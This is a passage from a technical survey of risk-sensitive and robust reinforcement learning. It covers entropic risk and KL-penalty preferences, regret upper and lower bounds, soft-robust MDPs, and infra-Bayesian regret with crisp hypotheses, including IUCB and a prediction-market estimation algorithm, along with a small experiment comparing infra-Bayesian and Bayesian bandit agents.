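For 100 tosses of the 0.8 coin at β = 1, nature raises the failure rate to 0.405 on every toss. This lowers the mean total to 59.5, and the KL penalties add 10.9, giving a value of 70.5. Grouping the tosses into batches of ten doesn't change this value, whereas the same grouping raised the nested CVaR value from 60 to 70.3.

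The best action depends on the state and the number of steps left, but not on past rewards. In the earlier two-step episode, the second choice is between a sure 0.4 and a fair gamble on 0 or 1. The gamble has an entropic value of 0.438 at β = 0.5 and 0.380 at β = 1. An agent with β = 0.5 therefore gambles and one with β = 1 takes the sure 0.4, whether the first reward was 0 or 2.

*Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds* (Liang and Luo, 2022) derives the same result from the independence property of expected utility. If one distribution has a higher entropic value than another, it still does after both are mixed in the same proportion with a third, because $E[e^{-\beta X}]$ is linear in the distribution. CVaR lacks this property. At τ = 3/4, the sure 0.4 ranks above the gamble, but mixing each option equally with a sure 2.4 reverses the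 order.

Additivity also has a drawback: at β = 1, the agent values each toss at 0.705 however many there are, even though good and bad luck largely cancel over 100 tosses. So it would exchange the 100 tosses for a sure 71, although the total falls below 71 only about 1% of the time. Applying entropic risk to large totals therefore requires a smaller β. At β = 0.1, the agent values the 100 tosses at 79.2.

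### Aversion to risk or doubt about the model

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent interpreted the KL penalty as doubt. In their *multiplier preferences*, P is the decision-maker's best model of the economy, which may be somewhat wrong. A plan f with utility u(f) has the value

$$\min_Q\{E_Q[u(f)]+\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\},\qquad \theta=\frac1\beta.$$

A large θ expresses confidence in the model, because nature then incurs a large penalty for departing from it.

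In 2006, Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini generalised this to *variational preferences*, which replace θKL(Q‖P) with any convex penalty c(Q). A penalty that is zero on a set of distributions and infinite outside it gives the credal-set rule. Variational preferences apply the formula for convex risk measures to utilities, and on a finite set of outcomes they correspond to cash-additive infradistributions. Under their central axiom, if two plans are mixed with the same sure outcome in the same proportions, replacing that outcome with another never reverses the preference between them. Changing the proportions may reverse it, but never does with a credal set.

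Whether the penalty really expresses doubt depends on what nature is allowed to change. In Ellsberg's two-urn experiment, suppose the reference model says that the unknown urn holds either 30 or 70 red balls out of 100, with equal probability. A bet pays 1 if the ball is red. At β = 10, its values are:

| What nature can change | Known urn | Unknown urn |
|---|---|---|
| Only the composition of the unknown urn | 0.5 | 0.367 |
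| The composition and the draw | 0.069 | 0.069 |

In the first row, the agent prefers the known urn, as people usually do. In the second, it treats the two urns alike, because both bets win with probability 1/2 under P. The entropic objective in reinforcement learning corresponds to the second row. Its penalty covers all the randomness in the transitions, including transitions whose probabilities the agent knows exactly.

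Hansen and Sargent also suggest choosing θ according to how hard it would be to distinguish the worst-case model from P with the available data. For the coin at β = 1, the failure rate is 0.405 under the worst-case model and 0.2 under P. If the two models are equally likely to be true, picking the one that better fits the data is wrong about 24% of the time after ten tosses and about 1% of the time after 100. This much doubt about P is therefore reasonable after ten tosses but hard to justify after 100, unless the agent suspects that future tosses will differ from past ones.

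This partly answers Shah's question about where penalties come from, because when β represents doubt, evidence can limit its size. But such a β should shrink as data accumulate, and the regret bounds for entropic risk keep β fixed. A fixed β suits a permanent dislike of risk better than a doubt that learning can remove.

### Upper bounds on regret

Regret over T episodes has the same definition as for nested CVaR, and rewards at each step again lie between 0 and 1. Most of the papers use a negative β for caution, but the formulas below use a positive β.

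*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Fei, Yang and colleagues, 2020) proved the first regret bounds for this objective. For each state and action, its value-iteration algorithm averages $e^{-\beta(r+V)}$ over past visits, where $r$ is the reward and $V$ is the estimated value of the next state. It then subtracts a bonus and takes a logarithm to convert the result back into a value. Subtracting the bonus makes the estimate optimistic, because a smaller average means a higher value. The regret bound contains the factor $e^{3\beta H^2}$, whose exponent grows with the square of the episode length $H$.

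The H² came from the analysis. Each step back through the Bellman equation takes a logarithm, and the proof allowed every one of these logarithms to magnify the error by up to $e^{\beta H}$. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, removed the problem by working with $W_h=e^{-\beta V_h}$. For a fixed policy,

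$$W_h(s)=e^{-\beta r_h}\,E_{s'\sim P_h}[W_{h+1}(s')].$$

This equation is linear, and it multiplies an error in $W_{h+1}$ by $e^{-\beta r_h}$, which is at most 1. The logarithm is taken only at the end, where it magnifies the error by a factor of at most $e^{\beta H}$. The new algorithm also uses a smaller bonus near the end of the episode, when less reward remains uncertain.

The dual formula gives another explanation. At step h, nature may multiply a transition probability by up to about $e^{\beta(H-h)}$. If it could do this at every step of the same trajectory, the product would be about $e^{\beta H^2/2}$. But the worst-case distribution gives each trajectory the weight

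$$\frac{dQ^*}{dP}=\frac{e^{-\beta R}}{E_P[e^{-\beta R}]}\le e^{\beta H}.$$

A bound that treats the steps separately does not reflect this limit. When applied to entropic risk, the bound by Xu and colleagues for general nested objectives still contains a factor of about $e^{\beta H^2/4}$.

Liang and Luo reached the same rate as the 2021 paper with algorithms that estimate the whole distribution of future rewards. One may need memory of order $S^H$. Liang and Luo proved that another always selects the same policies as a simpler algorithm that stores only the exponentials $W_h$, so keeping the full distribution gives it no statistical advantage.

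The best current bound comes from Essakine and Vernade, whose May 2026 paper also covers regret. With G again the largest total reward that an episode can yield, and up to logarithms, the main term of their bound is

$$\frac{2\sinh(\beta G/2)}{\beta}\sqrt{SAHT}.$$

For large βG, the first factor is about $e^{\beta G/2}/\beta$, so the exponent is half that of the earlier bounds. As β tends to zero, the factor tends to G. In that limit, if G is close to H and the transition probabilities can differ from step to step, the bound becomes the usual $\sqrt{H^3SAT}$ for expected rewards.

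| Upper bound | Main term | First factor at β = 0.5, H = G = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fei and colleagues, 2020 | $\frac{e^{3\beta H^2}-1}{\beta}\,S\sqrt{AT}$ | 3 × 10⁶⁵ |
| Fei and colleagues, 2021; Liang and Luo, 2022 | $\frac{e^{\beta H}-1}{\beta}\,HS\sqrt{AT}$ | 295 |
| Essakine and Vernade, 2026 | $\frac{2\sinh(\beta G/2)}{\beta}\sqrt{SAHT}$ | 24 |

Essakine and Vernade's improvement comes from measuring the error in $W_1$ relative to $W_1$ itself. The size of this relative error depends on

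$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e^{-\beta R})}{E[e^{-\beta R}]^2}=\chi^2(Q^*\|P),$$

where the chi-squared divergence on the right is the mean of (dQ*/dP − 1)² under P. It measures the mismatch between the trajectories the learner sees, which come from P, and the ones that determine the entropic value, which are typical of Q*. In experiments on an eight-state environment, their algorithm had lower regret than earlier ones, and its advantage grew with the size of β.

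Using G instead of H matters when rewards are sparse. If the total reward in a 1,000-step episode is at most 1, the first factor at β = 1 is only 1.04. However, the full bound has a second term, which grows only logarithmically with T but contains $e^{\beta H}$, here $e^{1000}$. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for such an environment at any realistic T, even though its main term is small.

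### Rare bad episodes and the lower bound

As in the bandit, the exponential factor arises because an event that is almost too rare to observe can still have a large effect on the value. It isn't an effect of the units. The entropic value of an episode lies between 0 and H whatever β is, so a learner that never improves has regret of at most TH.

Suppose an action gives a total reward of G = 20, but fails and gives 0 once in about 22,000 episodes. At β = 0.5, this failure probability is $e^{-\beta G}$. The failures lower the mean by less than 0.001 but lower the entropic value from 20 to 18.6.

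The size of the regret follows from a comparison with a slightly safer action, whose failure probability is smaller by a fraction x. Telling the two apart takes about $e^{\beta G}/x^2$ tries, and the difference in value is about x/(2β). Essakine and Vernade's hard environments have about SAH such options. The agent chooses how long to wait, which branch of a tree to follow and which action to take at the end, and only one combination is safer than the rest. Over T episodes each option gets about T/(SAH) tries, so values of x below about $\sqrt{SAH\,e^{\beta G}/T}$ go unnoticed. Losing x/(2β) in every episode adds up to a regret of order

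$$\frac{e^{\beta G/2}}{\beta}\sqrt{SAHT}.$$

This matches the main term of their upper bound, up to logarithms.

Establishing a correct lower bound took several attempts. The 2020 paper by Fei and colleagues reduced the problem to a bandit and stated a bound with the factor $(e^{\beta H/2}-1)/\beta$. Liang and Luo found a mistake in its last step, which converted the bound from episodes to time steps. The corrected bound keeps the exponential factor but loses a factor of about √H. Liang and Luo also proved a bound that includes S and A, with the factor $(e^{\beta H/6}-1)/\beta$, but only for risk-seeking agents. The construction of Essakine and Vernade covers both cases, using rare successes for risk-seeking agents and rare failures for risk-averse ones.

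These lower bounds concern environments in which one rare event determines the outcome of the whole episode. One hundred separate coin tosses are much easier, because the learner can estimate the value of each toss and add up the results. At β = 1, the error of the sum is about 5/√T after T episodes, only ten times the error for a single toss. *Cascaded Gaps* (2022) derives regret bounds that depend on how much worse the suboptimal actions are, and finds exponential improvements over worst-case bounds in suitable environments.

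### Soft-robust decision processes

The Bellman equation with a KL penalty also describes a *soft-robust MDP*. In this model, nature may choose any transition probabilities, unlike in an ordinary robust MDP, but incurs a penalty D for departing from the reference model. Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, proved that a soft-robust MDP is equivalent to a decision process with a convex risk measure at every step, provided D is that measure's penalty function. Every stationary policy then has the same value in both problems, and the best deterministic policy is the same. Ordinary robust MDPs are the special case in which D is zero or infinite.

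Zhang and colleagues' definition differs from Ruszczyński's Markov risk measures when the policy is randomised. In their definition, nature can change the transitions but not the agent's own random choices, so it better fits the idea of a hypothesis about the environment. For example, a fair coin flip between the two bets in the earlier CVaR example, which were worth 0.4 and 0, is worth 0.2 under their definition and 0 under Ruszczyński's.

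It also helps with computation. Under Ruszczyński's definition, policy gradient, which improves a policy in small steps, can stop at a policy that isn't the best. Zhang and colleagues prove that under their definition it approaches the best policy if the worst-case model visits every state with at least some minimum probability. But the gradient is an average over trajectories from the worst-case model, and a learner with data only from the reference model can't sample those directly.

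Static and nested entropic values are equal without discounting but can differ with it. Zhang and colleagues study an endless process in which a reward t steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times as much, and they discount nature's penalties too. Applying entropic risk to the total discounted reward instead leaves the penalties undiscounted. For a reward of 1 received one step ahead with probability 0.8, with γ = 0.5 and β = 1, the nested value is 0.352 and the static value is 0.378. Under the static objective, an agent t steps into the process acts as if its risk parameter were $\beta\gamma^t$, so it becomes less cautious over time. A Markov policy is still enough, but only if the state records the time.

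For learning, Zhang and colleagues consider a fixed dataset of transitions collected under the reference model. Their algorithm estimates

$$Z(s,a)=E_{s'\sim P(\cdot|s,a)}\big[e^{-\beta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')}\big],$$

where Q(s′,a′) is now the value of action a′ in state s′. Z is an ordinary mean, which the algorithm can fit by least squares. It then recovers the values from $Q=r-\frac\gamma\beta\log Z$ and repeats. To find a policy within ε of the best, the number of samples needed is at most of order

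$$C^2\Big(\frac{e^{\beta/(1-\gamma)}}{\beta}\Big)^2\frac{\log|\mathcal F|}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}.$$

$\mathcal F$ is the set of functions the algorithm can fit, and it must nearly contain the true Z. C limits how much more often a state-action pair may occur under a perturbed model than in the data. The dataset must therefore cover situations that are rare under the reference model but common under a perturbed one.

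At γ = 0.9, the squared factor is about 740 for β = 0.1 and 490 million for β = 1. It also grows without limit as β tends to zero, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that β should be neither too large nor too small. The growth for small β probably comes from the proof, because the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning as β tends to zero, and the regret bounds for entropic risk approach the ordinary ones. At least some of the growth for large β is unavoidable. Essakine and Vernade cite a lower bound by Mortensen and Talebi for discounted entropic problems that grows like $e^{\beta/(1-\gamma)}$ even if the learner has a simulator.

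*Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves a different equivalence, in which nature changes the rewards and the penalty falls on the agent's policy. For example, suppose nature can shift the vector of rewards for two actions by a distance of up to 0.1. Under the worst shift, an agent that always takes the same action loses 0.1 per step. An agent that picks either action with equal probability loses 0.071, because nature has to divide the shift between them. Planning for the worst case is therefore equivalent to penalising concentrated policies. Since the transitions never change, an agent can learn a reward-robust policy from samples of the reference model.

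In all of these results, any training data come from the reference model:

| Result | Source of the data |
|---|---|
| Regret bounds by Fei and colleagues, Liang and Luo, and Essakine and Vernade | the learner's own episodes in the reference model |
| Lower bound by Mortensen and Talebi | a simulator of the reference model |
| Policy gradient by Zhang and colleagues | no data: the model is known |
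| Fixed-dataset algorithm by Zhang and colleagues | transitions from the reference model |
| *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* | transitions from the reference model, with only the rewards in doubt |

The guarantees therefore don't cover the case where nature generates the data. In that case, as with CVaR, the learner would apply its caution twice. If nature actually made the 0.8 coin fail 40.5% of the time, a learner using entropic risk at β = 1 would value each toss at 0.472 instead of 0.705.

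## Infra-Bayesian regret and what is learnable with crisp hypotheses

Infra-regret applies when nature generates the learner's data, a case the risk-averse guarantees do not cover. With crisp hypotheses, nature can choose any distribution from a credal set without penalty.

### Regret against a worst-case value

A crisp hypothesis M assigns a credal set M(a) to each action a. The action may be one pull of an arm or a policy for a whole episode. The set contains distributions over what the learner will observe, and the reward is a known function of the action and the observation. Write

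$$f_M(a)=\min_{Q\in M(a)}E_Q[r],\qquad V_M=\max_a f_M(a).$$

In each round the learner picks an action, nature picks a distribution from that action's set, and the learner sees an observation drawn from it. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define the regret under M as

$$\max_{\nu}\Big(T\,V_M-E_\nu\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T r_t\Big]\Big),$$

where ν ranges over every way for nature to behave that M allows. Nature may change its choice in every round and react to what the learner did before.

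This maximum is never negative, because it includes the case where nature always uses the worst distribution for the learner's action. The regret can still be negative under nature's actual behavior. For example, if a coin's success rate may lie anywhere from 0.6 to 1 and is actually 0.8, the regret is −0.2 per round.

Several hypotheses can be true at once. If nature uses a rate of 0.9 throughout, then "at least 0.6", "at least 0.8" and "exactly 0.9" are all true. A learner with low regret under every hypothesis in its class earns, on average, at least about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees, as Appel and Kosoy note, and it doesn't have to identify that hypothesis.

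Research on adversarial bandits usually uses a stricter standard than infra-regret, *external regret*, which compares the learner with the best fixed action in hindsight. Suppose one arm's success rate lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and another's between 0.4 and 0.8. A learner that always pulls the second arm has no infra-regret. If the actual rates are 0.7 for the first arm and 0.4 for the second, its external regret is 0.3 per round.

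### Finitely many arms

With K arms, Exp3, a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits, already has low infra-regret. It keeps an estimate of each arm's total reward and draws arms at random, with probabilities that grow exponentially in these estimates. When it pulls an arm, it divides the reward by the probability of pulling that arm, which makes the estimates correct on average however nature chooses the rewards.

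Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $m_t(a)$ be the mean reward that nature would give arm a in round t. It depends on the history but not on the learner's draw in that round. Exp3 guarantees that, for every arm a,

$$E\Big[\sum_t m_t(a)\Big]-E\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\le B(T),$$

with B(T) of order √(KT log K). Now let M be any true hypothesis and a* its best arm. Each $m_t(a^*)$ is the mean of some distribution in M(a*), so it is at least $V_M$. Therefore

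$$T\,V_M\le E\Big[\sum_t m_t(a^*)\Big]\le E\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]+B(T),$$

and the infra-regret is at most B(T). The argument covers every crisp hypothesis at once, and the learner needs no list of them.

*Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same comparison for zero-sum games. For rewards between −1 and 1, it bounds the regret of Tsallis-INF, a relative of Exp3, by 8√(KT) + 2. No algorithm can improve on the √(KT) rate even for ordinary bandits, the special case in which each credal set holds one distribution.

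Even ordinary UCB achieves low infra-Bayesian regret. The essay *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* proves that a learner can succeed by pulling the arm with the best average and exploring ever more rarely. A similar argument gives a rate for UCB, which scores each arm by its average plus a bonus of √(2 ln T/n) after n pulls. Given the past, every reward from the best arm a* has a mean of at least $V_M$, so with high probability the score of a* never drops below $V_M$. Whenever the learner pulls another arm, that arm's score is at least as high, so its average is at least $V_M$ minus its bonus. Summing over all pulls gives a total shortfall of order √(KT log T). UCB has no such guarantee for external regret, because nature can predict its pulls and put the rewards on other arms.

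Randomising does help with the earlier urn, where a fair coin flip between the colours guarantees 0.5 if nature must fix the contents before the flip. Exp3's inequality also holds for mixtures of arms, so Exp3 approaches 0.5 per round, while a predictable learner is guaranteed only 0.3. The bound of Ito and colleagues implies that Tsallis-INF's regret against the best single colour becomes negative after about 800 rounds.

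### CVaR regret and infra-regret can disagree

The credal set for CVaR at τ = 1/2 around a 0.8 coin contains the success rates from 0.6 to 1. One might hope that a learner with low regret of one kind also has low regret of the other. Two examples, each with the coin and a sure reward, show that it may not:

| Nature's rate | Sure reward | Learner | Long-run choice | CVaR regret per round | Infra-regret per round |
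|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | Exp3 | coin | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | CVaR learner | sure reward | 0 | 0.05 |

In the first case, Exp3 favors the coin for its higher mean, although the coin's CVaR is only 0.6. In the second, the coin guarantees 0.6, but the CVaR learner values it at 0.2 because it applies caution twice.

Infra-regret also has a different rate from CVaR regret, without the factor of 1/√τ, because the learner only has to collect enough reward and doesn't need to know how much worse nature could have made things.

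### Infinitely many arms: IUCB

Exp3's bound is useless when the arms form a continuum. Kosoy therefore puts structure on the hypotheses instead of limiting the number of arms.

One of her examples is a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights each day. Residents make a fixed average number of leisure trips, which the city doesn't know, and divide them unpredictably between the beach and the cinema. The reward is minus the time drivers spend waiting. This isn't an ordinary bandit problem, because the split between destinations has no fixed distribution. Adversarial algorithms don't help, because there are infinitely many settings and drivers may react abruptly to a small change.

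In Kosoy's *linear imprecise bandits*, the learner observes an outcome y, such as the number of trips on each road. A hypothesis θ requires the mean outcome of arm x to satisfy equations

$$F(x,\theta,E[y])=0$$

that are linear in θ and in the mean outcome. Nature may use any distribution that satisfies them. Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB (imprecise UCB), repeats three steps:

1. Among the remaining hypotheses, pick the one with the highest worst-case value.
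2. Pull the best arm for that hypothesis repeatedly and average the outcomes.
3. Once the average is precise enough to shrink the set of hypotheses substantially, discard those it contradicts and start again.

Nature may change the mean outcome from pull to pull, but the average of these means still satisfies the true equations because the equations are linear and the arm stays the same. The learner therefore keeps the true hypothesis with high probability. As long as the average outcome also fits the optimistic hypothesis, the learner earns roughly what that hypothesis guarantees, which is at least the true value. If the average outcome stops fitting, the learner can narrow its set of hypotheses, but only a limited number of times before the remaining ones nearly agree.

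After T rounds the main term of the regret is, up to logarithms,

$$\frac{R\,D_Z^2\,D_W^{5/6}}{S}\sqrt T.$$

$D_Z$ is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, and $D_W$ is the number of independent equations. $R$ measures how unevenly the equations scale across arms and hypotheses. $S$ is the sine of the angle at which the solutions meet the edge of the outcome set, and $S$ tends to zero as the solutions become tangent to that edge.

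Kosoy also proves a regret bound of order (log T)/g, where g is a gap between hypotheses. If an over-optimistic hypothesis leads the learner to a bad arm, the mean outcomes it allows for that arm must differ by at least g from those the true hypothesis allows. No mean outcome then fits both hypotheses, so the learner can detect the mistake. A gap between the arms' worst-case values alone would not ensure this, because both hypotheses could still allow the same mean outcome for the bad arm.

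### When hypotheses are only lower bounds

IUCB relies on equations, and inequalities can be much harder to learn. For example, let the arms x and the hypotheses θ be unit vectors in D dimensions, and suppose the learner sees only its reward. Under hypothesis θ, the mean reward of arm x is *at least* θ·x. The best arm is x = θ, with a value of 1.

Nature can pay 1 − ε for every arm except those in a small cap around θ, where the hypothesis requires more. All arms outside the cap then look the same, so the learner can find it only by luck. The cap covers a fraction of the sphere of order $\varepsilon^{(D-1)/2}$. If ε is a small multiple of $T^{-2/(D-1)}$, the learner will probably miss the cap in all T rounds and lose ε each time. Its regret is then of order

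$$T^{(D-3)/(D-1)}.$$

For D = 21 the exponent is 0.9. Over a million rounds, $T^{0.9}$ is about 250,000, while √T is 1,000.

Kosoy proves a lower bound with the same exponent for a related family, whose equations become inequalities as S tends to zero. She also reports that hypotheses consisting of an inequality on the expected reward often have poor regret bounds for similar reasons. When reward is the only feedback, her linear equations either fix the mean reward or leave it unconstrained. Including powers of the reward in the outcome can avoid this limitation, because a hypothesis can then constrain several moments.

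This problem arises with CVaR hypotheses. For a coin that succeeds with probability at least τ, the CVaR credal set consists of all success rates at or above a lower bound. Suppose arm x has a reference success rate of (3 + θ·x)/4. At τ = 1/2, nature may use any rate from (1 + θ·x)/2 to 1, which is the hard problem above with rescaled rewards. On the risk reading, the coins succeed at the reference rate itself, so the learner faces an ordinary linear bandit, with regret of order D√T up to logarithms. Learning can therefore be far harder under ambiguity than under risk when there are many arms, although it was slightly easier with few arms.

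Even with equations, a good regret bound doesn't guarantee a practical algorithm. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give a polynomial-time learner with regret of order √T, up to logarithms, when the arms and the outcomes each fill a ball. It scores arm x by

$$\min_y\{r(x,y)+\lambda\,p(x,y)\},$$

where p is small if the combination of arm and mean outcome resembles past data. This resembles the dual formula for a convex risk measure, but here the penalty reflects what the learner hasn't yet seen, while nature still faces a hard limit. The problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex, as they do when nature chooses probabilities for a finite list of results. It is also NP-hard if the arms form a general polytope.

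### A general theory of robust regret

Appel and Kosoy extend Dylan Foster and colleagues' theory of how hard a class of hypotheses is to learn. Its central quantity, the *decision-estimation coefficient*, measures how much a learner could be losing without getting evidence of it.

If every distribution in a credal set Ψ also belongs to a credal set Φ, data generated under Ψ can never contradict Φ, though data generated under Φ may contradict Ψ. Appel and Kosoy therefore use an asymmetric distance D(Ψ→Φ), the largest distance from a member of Ψ to the nearest member of Φ. They measure the distance between two distributions with the Hellinger distance, which is small when data hardly distinguish them.

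Let $\bar M$ be the learner's current estimate of how the environment responds. The robust coefficient is

$$\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\bar M)=\min_p\max_\mu\Big\{E\big[V_M-f_{\bar M}(a)\big]\ :\ E\big[D^2(\bar M(a)\to M(a))\big]\le\varepsilon^2\Big\}.$$

The learner draws its action a from p. An opponent then puts weights μ, which sum to at most one, on hypotheses M that the estimate nearly satisfies. Both expectations are sums weighted by μ and p. If the coefficient is small, some way of acting either earns nearly as much as the hypotheses guarantee or produces evidence against them. Because the weights may sum to less than one, a hypothesis slightly too far from the estimate can still receive some weight.

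The algorithm, called Estimations to Decisions, updates $\bar M$ in each round and acts according to the best p, after dropping hypotheses that the estimates have violated too often. With ε = √(β/T), the regret is at most

$$2T\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon+\alpha+2T\delta,$$

where $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon$ is now the coefficient for the worst possible estimate. With probability at least 1 − δ, β bounds the total squared distance between the estimates and any true hypothesis, and α bounds the total amount by which the estimates overstate the reward.

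With ordinary hypotheses, an accurate estimate can't overstate the reward by much, but with credal sets, an estimate can be consistent with a true hypothesis and still be too high. For example, if the hypothesis guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 from an arm that actually yields 0.8, an estimate of 0.9 satisfies the hypothesis but is 0.1 too high.

To keep both errors small, Appel and Kosoy's algorithm runs a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who makes money on average if the hypothesis is true and the market's estimate violates it. A pessimistic bettor profits when the estimate overstates the reward. The algorithm sets the estimate so that total wealth stays the same whatever happens. Each bettor's wealth therefore can't exceed that total, which limits the total error. For a finite class $\mathcal H$, β is at most ln(2|$\mathcal H$|/δ), and α is of order √(T log(1/δ)).

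If the estimation errors grow slowly enough, the theory determines whether regret of order $T^q$ is possible for some q < 1, but it doesn't always give the best q. For example, if the coefficient shrinks like √ε, the upper bound is about $T^{3/4}$ and the lower bound is about √T. For linear imprecise bandits, the theory improves the dependence on the dimension of the hypothesis space from $D_Z^2$ to $D_Z$.

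### Robust reinforcement learning

The same theory covers episodes with S states, A actions and H steps. The learner's "action" is now a policy for one episode, and its observation is the resulting trajectory. At each step nature picks the reward and next state from an unknown credal set, possibly depending on everything that has happened in the episode. If total rewards are at most 1, Appel and Kosoy obtain regret over T episodes of order

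$$H\sqrt{S^3AT},$$

up to logarithms. Their proof replaces each hypothesis with a simpler one that constrains only one recommended action in each state and step, by a single inequality. With finitely many states and actions, inequalities do no harm.

Tian and co-authors had studied the same problem as a game against an unknown opponent. Their bound is of order $H^2(SA)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ for rewards of up to 1 per step, and one factor of H comes from these larger rewards. After correcting for that factor, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the newer bound is smaller once T exceeds S⁷A, which is 40 million episodes with 10 states and 4 actions.

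Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is also computationally inefficient, and Kosoy and Pathak still listed an efficient version as an open problem in October 2026. A polynomial-time method with regret of order √T exists if the learner can see nature's choice at each step, but in a robust decision process the learner normally sees only the result.

The new bound applies to nested CVaR when it is interpreted as ambiguity, and it lacks the exponential factor that rarely visited states cause when nested CVaR is interpreted as risk. Nature can use such a state to lower the learner's reward only by sending the learner there, and each visit gives the learner data. If nature doesn't send the learner there, the learner earns more than in the worst case.

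### Which decision rules are learnable?

Kosoy has asked which rules for acting on a credal set, other than worst-case reasoning, allow learning. A decision rule here assigns a number to the credal set of long-run event frequencies possible under a policy. The rule is learnable for a class of hypotheses if a single learner's shortfall in that number tends to zero under every hypothesis in the class as the learner's horizon grows.

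Maximin is learnable for broad classes, such as finite environments in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. A fixed mixture of the worst-case and best-case means of one reward is also learnable for such classes. Rules whose value never falls when the credal set grows seem to be learnable too, since nature then helps the agent. But the sum of the worst-case values of two different rewards isn't learnable in general.

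A bandit with three hypotheses shows why. A safe arm yields an apple with probability 0.4 and an orange with probability 0.4. The rule adds the worst-case rate of apples to the worst-case rate of oranges.

| Hypothesis about the risky arm | Risky arm's value | Safe arm's value |
|---|---|---|
| Always an apple | 1 | 0.8 |
| Always an orange | 1 | 0.8 |
| Either fruit, as nature chooses | 0 | 0.8 |

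A learner that sees only apples must keep pulling the risky arm, in case the first hypothesis is true. If it sees only oranges, it must do the same in case the second is true. Under the third hypothesis, nature can produce only apples or only oranges, so the worst-case rate of each is zero. The learner's value is therefore 0 instead of 0.8, however many rounds it plays. The sum adds the worst case for apples to the worst case for oranges, although the two can't happen together. With a single reward, nature can't imitate a better hypothesis without giving the learner more reward.

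CVaR fails in a related way if we apply it to all the rewards the learner collects and then take the worst case over nature. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.7, and the other tosses a coin. The coin succeeds with probability exactly 0.9 under one hypothesis, and with any probability from 0 to 0.9 under another. At τ = 1/2, the learner should always toss the coin under the first hypothesis, which gives a CVaR of 0.8, and always take the 0.7 under the second.

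Now suppose the second hypothesis is true, and nature uses 0.9 for the first half of the learner's life and 0 afterwards. The learner has to toss the coin during the first half. Even if it switches as soon as the value drops to 0, its rewards are 0 with frequency 0.05, 0.7 with frequency 0.5 and 1 with frequency 0.45. The CVaR of these rewards is 0.63, less than the 0.7 the learner could have guaranteed. Their mean is 0.8, which is above 0.7, so maximin doesn't have this problem.

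CVaR therefore does not prevent learning if it only describes what nature may do in each round, but it can if it is also applied as extra caution to the learner's whole record. Entropic risk can be applied to that record without preventing learning, because its worst-case value is an increasing function of the worst-case mean of $-e^{-\beta r}$, which makes it equivalent to maximin with a different reward. Kosoy asked whether any essentially different rules are learnable, and the question is still open. If none are, that would be a new reason to choose maximin.

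### A working agent

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a proof-of-concept agent for problems without states. The agent stores an infradistribution as a finite list of pairs (m, b), the corners of the set of minimal pairs. Updating on an observation is linear and adds no pairs to the list. The agent can average hypotheses with prior weights, as a Bayesian would, or take their union and guard against the worst. With a single pair, its choices exactly matched those of a Bayesian agent.

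In one test, which required no learning, the success rate lay between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The agent always pulled the second arm, which guarantees a success rate of at least 0.4. A Bayesian agent certain of the wrong rates might pull the first arm and get 0.3, but one with a uniform prior would also pull the second.

A second test involved a possible catastrophe. One arm succeeds with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, the better arm also has a small chance of paying −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent used a Bayesian prior over which arm was better but took the worst case over whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents below chose the action with the highest expected reward:

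| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent outperformed the Bayesian agent only when the Bayesian's prior was badly wrong. In mostly safe worlds it did far worse. Its median regret there was 39.6, equivalent to 99 pulls of the worse arm at 0.4 regret each. The agent identified the better arm but then avoided it, and pulling the worse arm could never reveal that the danger was absent, because that arm behaves identically in safe and risky worlds.

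The regret in the table is relative to the best policy for the actual world. Relative to what "safe or risky" guarantees, the agent had almost no regret. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their regret bounds are still linear. The experiment demonstrates cautious choice more than the kind of learning that the √T theorems describe.

### How much does low infra-regret guarantee?

The essay on performance guarantees calls the general guarantees currently provable for infra-Bayesian agents "pretty weak". Its main objection is that an agent may act foolishly whenever its environment is more favorable than the worst case its hypotheses allow.

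Suppose an agent gains 1 from a sunny day and loses 0.4 from touching a hot stove. Its only true hypothesis specifies the loss from touching the stove but leaves the weather open. The best value the agent can guarantee is 0, which it gets by never touching the stove if no day is sunny. If half the days are sunny, an agent that touches the stove every day still averages 0.1 per day, which is above the guaranteed value, so its infra-regret is negative.

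If the class also contains the sharper, true hypothesis that each day is sunny with probability at least 0.4, the guaranteed value rises to 0.4, and touching the stove every day adds 0.3 per day to the regret. But this hypothesis is false if the weather comes in long spells. One could instead require a minimum amount of sunshine per month or per year, but spells that keep getting longer would eventually violate the requirement for any fixed period. The essay points out that the period can't grow with the agent's lifetime either, because learnability requires the hypotheses to stay the same as the horizon grows.

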